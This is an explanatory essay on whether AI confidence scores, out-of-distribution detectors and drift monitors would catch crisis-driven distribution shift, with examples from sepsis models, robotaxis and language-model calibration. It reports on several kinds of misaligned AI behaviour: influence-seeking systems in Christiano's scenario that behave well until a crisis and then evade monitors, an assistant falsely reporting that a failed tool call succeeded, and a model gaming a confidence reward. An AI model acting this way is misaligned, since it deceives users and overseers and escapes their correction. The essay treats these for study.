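# Whether AI uncertainty estimates and drift detectors would flag crisis conditions

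## What the alarms measure and what a crisis changes

Machine learning systems find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting sicker, banks to score loans, and robotaxi companies to drive cars. The patterns hold only while the new cases resemble the old ones. Any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume there will be no shift, and that this assumption becomes doubtful once a system leaves controlled conditions.

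A war, pandemic, blackout or market collapse can put thousands of AI systems into unfamiliar conditions within days. Developers have alarms for this kind of distribution shift. A model can output how sure it is of an answer, and separate software can check whether incoming data still look like past data. It is much less clear whether these alarms would go off in a crisis, whether they would do so soon enough, and whether anyone could respond if thousands of systems raised them at once.

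### Three kinds of alarm

A hospital might use a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Every hour, the model reads measurements such as a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood counts, and estimates the probability that the patient will develop sepsis. Three different alarms could monitor the model.

**The model's confidence** applies to a single answer. In a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers, it is usually the probability the model gives its top answer. If the model puts 0.97 on "no sepsis", its confidence is 0.97. A hospital can have a nurse check every patient for whom that number is low. For language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three places to look for confidence: the probabilities of the words in the answer, a stated figure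 such as "I am 80% sure", and behavior such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree. When several language models work in a chain as an automated agent, confidence is the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop.

**An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector** checks one patient at a time. It scores how unfamiliar the patient is and flags the patient if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how far the model's internal representation of the patient lies from those of the training patients. Others reuse the model's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that a classifier's top probability tends to be lower on inputs from outside its training data, so a low value can indicate an unfamiliar input.

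That reuse is convenient, but it treats two different questions as one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence shows the model does not clearly favor one of the labels it knows, and a large distance shows that its internal representation of the input is unusual. Neither shows that the input comes from a different distribution. A borderline patient of a familiar type produces low confidence, while a patient with a new disease may look so much like textbook sepsis that neither measure flags the case.

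**A drift monitor** looks at many cases at once, comparing recent data with a *baseline*, the period or data set it treats as normal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a statistical test that measures how much a recent sample differs from an earlier one and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a critical value. The monitor can track the model's inputs, such as the number of fevers each week, or how often the model is wrong. Errors are more direct evidence, but counting them requires knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis, and the wait for that knowledge is called the *label delay*. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), a long delay makes tracking errors impractical, so developers watch the inputs or predictions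 instead, assuming that a change in them hints at worse performance.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model built with the records of 515,720 patients from two US healthcare systems. Before COMPOSER produces a risk score, it compares the patient with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the patient matches neither group well enough, it outputs "indeterminate" instead of a score. Across more than six million prediction windows, it did so in roughly 20% of the non-septic ones and 8% of the septic ones. The developers also proposed using the weekly or monthly rate of "indeterminate" outputs as a trigger for revising the model, so the OOD detector would supply the input to a drift monitor.

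Those percentages come from ordinary operation, and both missing measurements and unusual patients can trigger the label. A single "indeterminate" therefore gives almost no information about the outside world. A sudden jump in the weekly rate of "indeterminate" labels would give much more.

### Two ways the data can change

Write $X$ for everything the model reads about a patient and $Y$ for whether the patient gets sepsis. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors:

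$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

$P(X)$ is the mix of arriving patients. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of sepsis for a patient with given readings. A distribution shift can change either factor.

In a *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose a flood closes a nursing home and its residents move to the hospital. The average patient is now older and frailer, but any given combination of age, temperature and blood count carries the same risk as before. What the model learned is still true, but it may do badly on these patients because it had few examples of them to learn from.

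In a *concept shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same readings now imply a different outcome or call for a different action. The relationship the model learned is out of date, and its predictions can be wrong even on familiar inputs. Textbook definitions usually hold $P(X)$ fixed to distinguish concept shift from a change in the inputs.

A real crisis usually changes both the inputs a model receives and how those inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in a normal month, 100 of them with a fever, and 30 of those 100 have bacterial sepsis. Then a new virus brings in 200 extra patients, all with a fever and none with bacterial sepsis. The share of patients with a fever rises from 10% to 25%, a change in $P(X)$. The chance that a patient with a fever has bacterial sepsis falls from 30 in 100 to 30 in 300, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. A model that uses only fever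 to predict bacterial sepsis still outputs 30% for these patients, when the correct figure is now 10%.

How the change is classified depends partly on the model's inputs. If the records included a reliable test for the virus, feverish patients without the virus would have the same 30% risk as before. The new patients would form a separate group, and the shift would be mostly in $P(X)$. Without a test in the records, as happens early in a pandemic before one exists, the same event is also a concept shift.

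*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from 2020. The pandemic changed the mix of patients at the University of Michigan Hospital and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the hospital switched off its sepsis model that April.

A monitor that tracks temperatures would flag the invented epidemic because fevers more than double. The extra fevers would trigger the alarm, but the harm comes from the drop from 30% to 10%. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) notes that monitors without outcome data can detect only changes in $P(X)$. They would therefore miss a crisis that changed only $P(Y \mid X)$.

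### Scoring an alarm, and responding to it

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting by group size:

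$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model with a low ECE can still be useless. If it gave every patient the hospital's average sepsis rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors decide whom to treat. Calibration also depends on the population as well as the model. The epidemic above would quickly invalidate a calibration score based on last year's patients, even if the model stayed the same. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes the hope that confidence would drop along with accuracy as the data shift, so that people and software downstream could take the growing uncertainty into account.

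Language models often have no public calibration figures, even for normal conditions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

OOD detectors have their own measures. The *false positive rate* is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags. At 5%, a hospital with 1,000 familiar patients a day gets about 50 false flags a day in normal conditions. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a random novel input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.) AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, although many more inputs may then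 cross a fixed threshold. A detector with an excellent AUROC can therefore still flag every input or none, depending on where the threshold is set.

Once an alarm sounds, the system needs something else to do:

- *Deferral* hands the decision to a human.
- *Abstention* means declining to decide, whether or not a human takes over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers cases where an automated default steps in instead.
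- A *fallback* is the simpler behavior that a system adopts when it will not act normally. A robotaxi might pull over and stop.

The standard way to defer cases is to set a threshold on confidence. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, describes the result using *coverage*, the share of cases the model still handles, and *selective risk*, its error rate on those cases. If the sepsis model keeps 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 18 wrong, coverage is 90%, selective risk is 2%, and doctors have 100 cases to review. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. In a crisis, confidence might fall while the threshold stays the same. If that cut coverage to 50%, doctors would have 500 cases to review instead of 100, even if the number of patients had not grown.

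### Correlated failure

Whether these alarms would work in a crisis also matters to people who study AI risk. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a single malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. Its second half considers AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. In this scenario, society hands such systems more and more work until it could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail together.

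Christiano expects the breakdown to come when society is already under stress from a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Those failures make the shock bigger, which pushes other systems further from their training conditions until they start failing too, and people acting out of fear add to the damage.

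The passage combines two mechanisms, and alarms bear on them quite differently. Systems that fail because conditions have become strange are exactly what OOD detectors and drift monitors are for. A system that takes advantage of the chaos may be entirely competent and have nothing to be uncertain about. (The same worry applies to goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.)

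The opportunistic half is also the more disputed. In the comments under the essay, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai replied that causing a catastrophe might still be a faster or surer way to gain influence, for instance if the systems expected humans to take power back otherwise. Ngo thought the crux was whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. Ordinary brittle models could produce a cascade either way, but in Christiano's account it is the influence-seeking systems that make the damage permanent. Christiano also grants that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

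### What has to go right

Five conditions must hold for an alarm to prevent harm in a crisis. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The conditions are probably not independent, because a crisis that makes the models less reliable also exhausts the people who would respond to the alarms.

1. **The change is visible.** Something that the alarm reads has to change. A monitor on patients' temperatures is no use if temperatures look normal and only their meaning has shifted.
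2. **The detector responds.** The data may be different in plain sight while the model stays confident and the unfamiliarity score stays under its threshold.
3. **It responds in time.** Hodge and colleagues want monitors to cover both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. An alarm that depends on outcomes also has to wait out the label delay, and the harm may come first.
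4. **Someone can act.** There has to be a person or a procedure at the other end. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Where humans do receive the cases, the deferral rate alone gives no information about what happens to them next, a point that *READY or Not* (2026) makes about AI agents in companies.
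5. **The action is safe.** Switching off a sepsis model stops the false alerts, and it also takes away the true ones in what may be the hospital's worst month. Milder responses have problems too. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what staff should do differently for an "indeterminate" patient than for one with a low risk score.

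## Four views on whether the alarms would help

Experts disagree about which of those five conditions is weakest. The statisticians who design drift monitors treat detection as a solvable problem. Some machine learning researchers think the usual OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. Several engineers and lawyers who study robotaxis think the trouble starts after the alarm, when nobody has the capacity to respond. Others, including some in city government, want people outside the system to declare the emergency. These groups mostly write about different systems and seldom respond to one another, so some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

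### The alarms can work

The optimistic case starts from a comparison with ordinary software, which usually throws an error when given an input of the wrong type. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) complained that machine learning systems tend to fail silently instead, and looked for statistical tests that would produce a warning.

A crisis should be easy for such a test to detect. By a standard bound, the number of cases needed to estimate an error rate to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so detecting a 20-point jump in errors takes roughly a hundredth of the cases needed to detect a 2-point rise. Detection is also easier when the change affects most of the data. *Failing Loudly* varied the share of altered inputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran those experiments and found that deliberately deceptive alterations were the hardest kind to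 detect when they affected only a small share of inputs.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, criticize ordinary drift tests for two reasons. First, many flag any change, including changes that the model handles well. Second, running a test every day when it was designed to be used once makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false alarm rate and independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

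Their alternative tracks how badly the model is doing. The monitor computes an upper bound $\widehat{U}_S$ on the model's average loss (its error rate, for example) on the original data. As outcomes arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound $\widehat{L}^{(t)}_T$ on the average loss in use, and it raises an alarm when

$$\widehat{L}^{(t)}_T > \widehat{U}_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the deterioration that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound is built to hold at every moment at once, so the operator can check after every patient and the chance of *ever* getting a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance. The method assumes very little about what kind of shift has happened, so it also works when covariate shift and concept shift come together. In exchange, it needs at least some true outcomes, even if they arrive late.

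Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to remove that requirement by training a second model to predict the first model's error from the input alone. The monitor then tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error. The second model can be fairly inaccurate because it only has to rank most of the bad cases above the good ones, and it is often easier to learn which groups a model makes more errors on than to predict those groups' outcomes correctly. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases wrongly marked as high-error do not become more common in use. The researchers don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption doesn't prevent missed alarms, and like other monitors without outcome data, this one would miss a pure concept shift.

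*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that a monitor should adapt to mild shifts without raising an alarm, detect harmful ones quickly, and identify their cause. The example is again a sepsis model. An influx of young adults should not trigger an alarm, because the training data cover them well and their risk is easier to predict. A much older population should trigger one, as should a new microbe that is especially severe in children. These two shifts need different repairs, so staff need to know which has happened. WATCH distinguishes them by running one test on the inputs alone and another that also uses outcomes.

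When a system acts rather than only making predictions, the optimists propose that it ask for help. Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which makes trial and error a reasonable strategy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops that assumption. It treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

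Their first result is that, in general, an agent either asks a human mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The second is that if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, an agent that can ask for help will also learn it safely, and its rate of asking will fall toward zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from anything it has experienced. They give the example of a human doctor who supervises AI surgeons and takes over in tricky cases.

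The proofs assume a mentor who answers every request before the agent acts, and a measure of distance between situations that captures what matters about them. They also concern long-run performance, while a crisis is short. Over $T$ steps, the guaranteed limit on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, a run a thousand times longer lowers the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per step by only about 27%.

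For language models, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* for adding OOD detectors to *guard models*, which are classifiers that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. In their example, every function call in the guard model's training data succeeds and is labeled "safe". In use, a call fails, but the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned to treat function calls as safe and misses the lie, but an OOD detector can flag the error message as unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues would flag a conversation if the guard model labels it unsafe or the OOD detector finds it unfamiliar.

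They accept that this will flag some harmless conversations. Developers can add those to the training data so that they stop being novel, and a few false positives may be acceptable if a catastrophic failure is caught. In a crisis, though, many harmless conversations would become unusual in the same week, before anyone could retrain.

### The usual detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues don't think that better thresholds or bigger models will fix OOD detection in its current form. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "cat" because the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. Airplanes are easy to tell from cats, but the classifier had no reason to learn what makes airplanes different. A detector that reads the classifier's features or confidence can't recover that missing information.

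Several common repairs run into a version of the same problem:

- *Measuring the model's doubt about its own parameters*, for instance by training several models and checking whether they disagree. This kind of doubt shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited data it would vanish, although novel inputs would still exist.
- *Adding an "anything else" class.* This works if the examples of "anything else" resemble the novelty that eventually turns up. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a field where it is different each time.
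- *Modeling the inputs directly*, so that improbable inputs count as novel. A low probability under the old data is only half of the comparison.

Bayes' rule shows what the other half is. Write "old" for the training distribution and "new" for whatever the crisis produces. The odds that an input $x$ is new are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{new})}{p(x\mid\text{old})}\times\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}$$

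A model of the training data gives only $p(x\mid\text{old})$. The term $p(x\mid\text{new})$ depends on what the crisis looks like, which nobody knows in advance.

Detecting shifts from a model's output also conflicts with good engineering, because designers want the model to give the same answer when an image is a little noisy or comes from a different hospital's scanner. The better they succeed, the harder it is to tell from the output that anything changed. For mild shifts, Li and colleagues would often rather have a model that handles the change than one that flags it. When detection is the goal, they want new methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

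Feng and colleagues take roughly the view that a detector can be useful even if it measures the wrong thing, as long as what it measures correlates with the right thing. They ask only that the detector catch some failures that the guard model misses, and in their tests it did. But Li and colleagues also found that the features that best reveal one kind of novelty can be poor at revealing another, so a good record on past surprises is weaker evidence about the next crisis than it seems.

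### The response is the bottleneck

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. Autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He told Fortune that it did not look like a software failure in the cars.

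On this account, the alarm worked, and a more sensitive one would have added to the backlog. Waymo's explanation is similar. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the company said that requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals had overwhelmed its ability to respond. Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether the failure should have been foreseen. Waymo called the blackout a "unique challenge", while Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

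The same concern appears in the statistical literature. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that each detection requires a manual response, so operators need to be able to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. This is good advice for normal times, but in a crisis the alarms may all be true, and a limit on false alarms would not reduce the number that need a response.

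Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three guesses about what went wrong, any of which would leave even a perfectly calibrated car stuck. The outage might have cut the wireless link to the remote assistants. The assistants might have been reachable but unable to suggest anything the cars' software would accept. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, so that delays grew longer than the staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to fix if the company handles each car separately.

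Koopman and the lawyers want companies to prepare for crises and to prove that they have. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in a law review article on regulating robotaxis, would require companies to take part in emergency simulations that include lost communications, staff shortages and overwhelmed remote assistants. They doubt companies will prepare enough unless forced to, because a company that maximizes profit won't pay for cars that sit idle except in a disaster, and laws against price-gouging limit what it could earn from them during one. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to show regulators that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal that the federal government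 should regulate remote operations and make sure they have backup.

Besides adding staff, a company can change how the cars behave. Waymo's response included a software update meant to take the cars through dark intersections "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. This reduces the number of requests by having the cars handle more cases themselves, which is an improvement only if they are usually right.

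### People outside the system should declare the emergency

An emergency manager may know that a city has lost power before any robotaxi has enough data to detect it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors that the trouble with the robotaxi fleet began "almost immediately", The Voice reported. The city had the information but no good way to use it. Mass Transit (2026) described the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive from inside the department about a car blocking a fire truck. Walker Smith calls local officials some of the best informed and least empowered people in the field.

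The other argument is for coordination, because a car can assess its own intersection correctly without any information about which streets the fire department needs. Walker Smith and Wansley would let emergency officials temporarily control how companies deploy robotaxis in an evacuation. Companies would have to give priority to people inside the evacuation zone and carry them for free, and the government could reimburse the companies. Officials would also decide in advance how many vehicles the state's emergency plans require, and regulators would divide that number among the companies by market share.

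San Francisco's agencies have made a broader and vaguer request. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, wrote to the state regulator for itself and the emergency management, fire and police departments, urging industry, regulators and public agencies to work together on better responses. The state has already moved some way toward outside control with the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, which let local emergency officials electronically order robotaxis out of an emergency zone.

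An emergency declaration works best when the emergency is sudden, local and obvious, because someone has to notice a slow one before declaring it. The order also has to reach the machines, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks along with the traffic signals. A declaration can clear a street of robotaxis, but it contains too little information for a bank to work out which of its loan models has stopped working.

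### Where the views fit together, and where they part

Walker Smith and Wansley hold two of these positions, which are consistent because someone who expects the response to fail has good reason to want officials involved early.

The disagreement over detection is also narrower than it seems. Li and colleagues object to judging a single input with a model trained only on the old data. A drift monitor compares a whole sample of new data with the old, and Rabanser and colleagues say their method cannot decide whether any one input is novel. The objection still partly applies, because the best-performing approach in Rabanser and colleagues' work first passes the data through a trained classifier. They concede that the inputs could change while the classifier's output stayed the same, though they think this is very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it.

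An official declaration could improve the detectors by raising $P(\text{new})/P(\text{old})$ in the odds formula above, so that weaker evidence from each input would be enough to justify caution. The theory of asking for help conflicts most sharply with the critics of robotaxi operations, because its proofs assume a mentor who always answers and the critics expect that mentor to be overwhelmed.

That leaves seven questions on which the answer could change which view looks right.

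- **Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?** Deferral by threshold depends on it. Li and colleagues expect confident mistakes whenever a novel input shares the right features with a familiar class.
- **Is the novelty visible to the alarm?** The case that large shifts are easy to detect assumes that it is. In a pure concept shift it isn't, at least for a monitor that reads only the inputs.
- **How fast does the alarm sound?** Prinster and colleagues argue that tests like Podkopaev and Ramdas's tend to be slower to detect harmful shifts than the family of methods WATCH builds on. Both have to wait out the label delay.
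- **Would a system with the wrong goal look uncertain?** Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and a competent system pursuing the wrong goal may not be in one. Feng and colleagues' detectors score the conversation from outside, so they might flag strange behavior even if the system producing it has no doubts.
- **Can people absorb the requests?** If they can't, improving the detectors may do little good or even make things worse. If better software can keep the requests rare, staffing matters less.
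- **Is stopping safe?** Walker Smith argues that a car pausing in a live traffic lane has not reached a safe state. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the blackout.
- **Who should declare the emergency?** Koopman thinks that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, which leaves the decision with the operator. Walker Smith and Wansley would give emergency officials control during an evacuation, even over a company that believes its cars are coping.

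## Whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

When conditions change, a model's confidence usually falls, but its accuracy tends to fall further. The gap matters because a deferral system compares confidence with a threshold chosen under the old conditions.

### What a fixed threshold lets through

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a day and has only two levels of confidence. On a normal day it gives 95% to 800 cases and 70% to the other 200, and it is right exactly that often in each group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The operator sends every case below 80% confidence to a human and accepts the model's answers on the other 800, of which 40 (5%) are wrong.

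Then a crisis cuts accuracy to 60%, while average confidence drops only to 80%. Suppose the model now gives 95% to 400 cases and gets 300 of them right, and gives 70% to 600 cases and gets 300 of those right. Weighting each group's gap by its size gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.4\times|0.75-0.95| + 0.6\times|0.50-0.70| = 0.20$$

The threshold now sends 600 cases to humans instead of 200, but the model gets 100 of the remaining 400 wrong. This 25% error rate is five times the normal rate, and the model makes more errors in total than on a normal day, when it handles twice as many cases. Anyone who took the 95% at face value would expect 20 errors. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because these 400 are already the cases with the highest confidence.

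### Correcting confidence with old data

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "no sepsis" scores 3 and "sepsis" scores 0, softmax gives "no sepsis" a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^0)\approx 0.95$. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$ before softmax is applied. With $T=2$, the probability drops to 0.82. This changes the confidence but not the top label. After training, developers choose the $T$ that makes the true labels most probable on labeled cases the model has not seen.

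$T$ therefore reflects how overconfident the model was on those cases. If new conditions cut accuracy on patients like this one to 60%, the right $T$ would be about 7.4, but no one could tell that from the old data.

If a crisis changes only how common a disease is, a classifier's confidence can be corrected using an estimate of the new prevalence, without knowing any individual patient's outcome. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a pandemic and a classifier that reads lung X-rays. Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 20% chance of viral pneumonia when 5% of patients have it. If 30% of patients now have it, and the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, Bayes' rule raises the patient's chance to 67%. In general, though, keeping confidence right in a crisis is as hard as finding out how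 accurate the model is, because Moreo proved that a perfect method for either calibrating a classifier on new data or predicting its accuracy there could be used to do the other.

To build an *ensemble*, a developer trains several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting points, then averages their probabilities. The copies tend to agree where the training data made the answer clear, and may disagree elsewhere. If three copies give a label probabilities of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.35, the average is 0.74. Averaging adjusts confidence by different amounts in different cases, and the adjustment can grow on new data without anyone refitting the ensemble. The method fails when the copies make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learned from the same examples.

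### Image classifiers

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They tested uncorrected networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and several methods that add randomness inside a single network. They corrupted images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online ads, replacing a growing share of its categorical data with random values.

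Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. The methods had similarly low calibration errors on mildly corrupted images, but the error of temperature scaling rose sharply on badly corrupted ones. The table gives the 75th percentile of expected calibration error (ECE) over all the altered versions of each data set, so a quarter of the versions had an error at least that high.

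| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Ensembles did best on images, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their extra size. On the ad data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Ensembles didn't lower the ECE there either, although they did better on most other measures. In a test on DNA from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

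Artificially blurring images is a poor way to simulate how data changes at a new hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from different patient populations and tissue slides with different stains.

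Their results are more encouraging. Models fine-tuned from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied dataset, were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data than models trained from scratch. In a further test, they traced the improvement to the earlier training rather than the models' size. Ensembles of three models also helped. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned models, with temperature scaling applied to each model before averaging.

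Roschewitz and colleagues found that mixing unrelated photographs of textures into the data used for the correction was a simple way to improve results for single models. About one texture photo for every ten ordinary images worked well. Doing the same for ensembles often made them worse. Methods designed for distribution shift did not reliably beat the simpler ones.

Better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data, so a hospital might get confidence estimates that are more reliable in a crisis but less reliable on every ordinary day. The shifts in the study were also stable differences between places, machines and populations, whereas conditions in the first week of an epidemic may be less orderly.

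### Language models

Without special training, language models' stated confidence (*verbalized confidence*) is often far too high. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 23% of factual questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.66.

The CoCA training method has the model state its confidence before it answers. The training software samples several answers to each question, calculates the share $\hat p$ that are correct, and gives the stated confidence $s$ a reward of $-(s-\hat p)^2$. A separate reward for correct answers stops the model from raising its score by giving useless answers with low confidence, as it did when trained for accuracy first and confidence afterward.

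Li, Wu and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. The 3-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on programming. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less on factual questions (0.58 to 0.26) and somewhat more on programming (0.22 to 0.16). They also tried a *probe*, a small network that estimates confidence from the language model's internal state. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted to mathematics had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics and 0.71 on programming.

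*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first estimate was trained to match the share of sampled answers that were correct, and the second to match whether the particular answer was correct. Training again used only mathematics. The results below are for the second estimate from the 7-billion-parameter model. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

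| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

The ECE fell on every test but stayed highest on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time and good calibration matters most. On GPQA, the stated confidence became much more realistic on average but, oddly, was no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

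Other kinds of training can worsen calibration. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the same model only for correct answers, its ECE on GPQA rose from 0.419 to 0.609. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that accuracy-only training worsened calibration on unfamiliar subjects. Fine-tuning on calibrated confidence largely corrected the overall level of confidence on those subjects, and further training that rewarded good confidence estimates raised AUROC on them from 61% to over 71% for four of the five methods tested.

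A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work may run into the same problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best early in training and then worsened, while accuracy improved only slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on easy science questions had an ECE of 6.5% on those questions and 25% on commonsense questions. Keeping the final model's probabilities close to those of an early copy cut the commonsense figure to about 12%.

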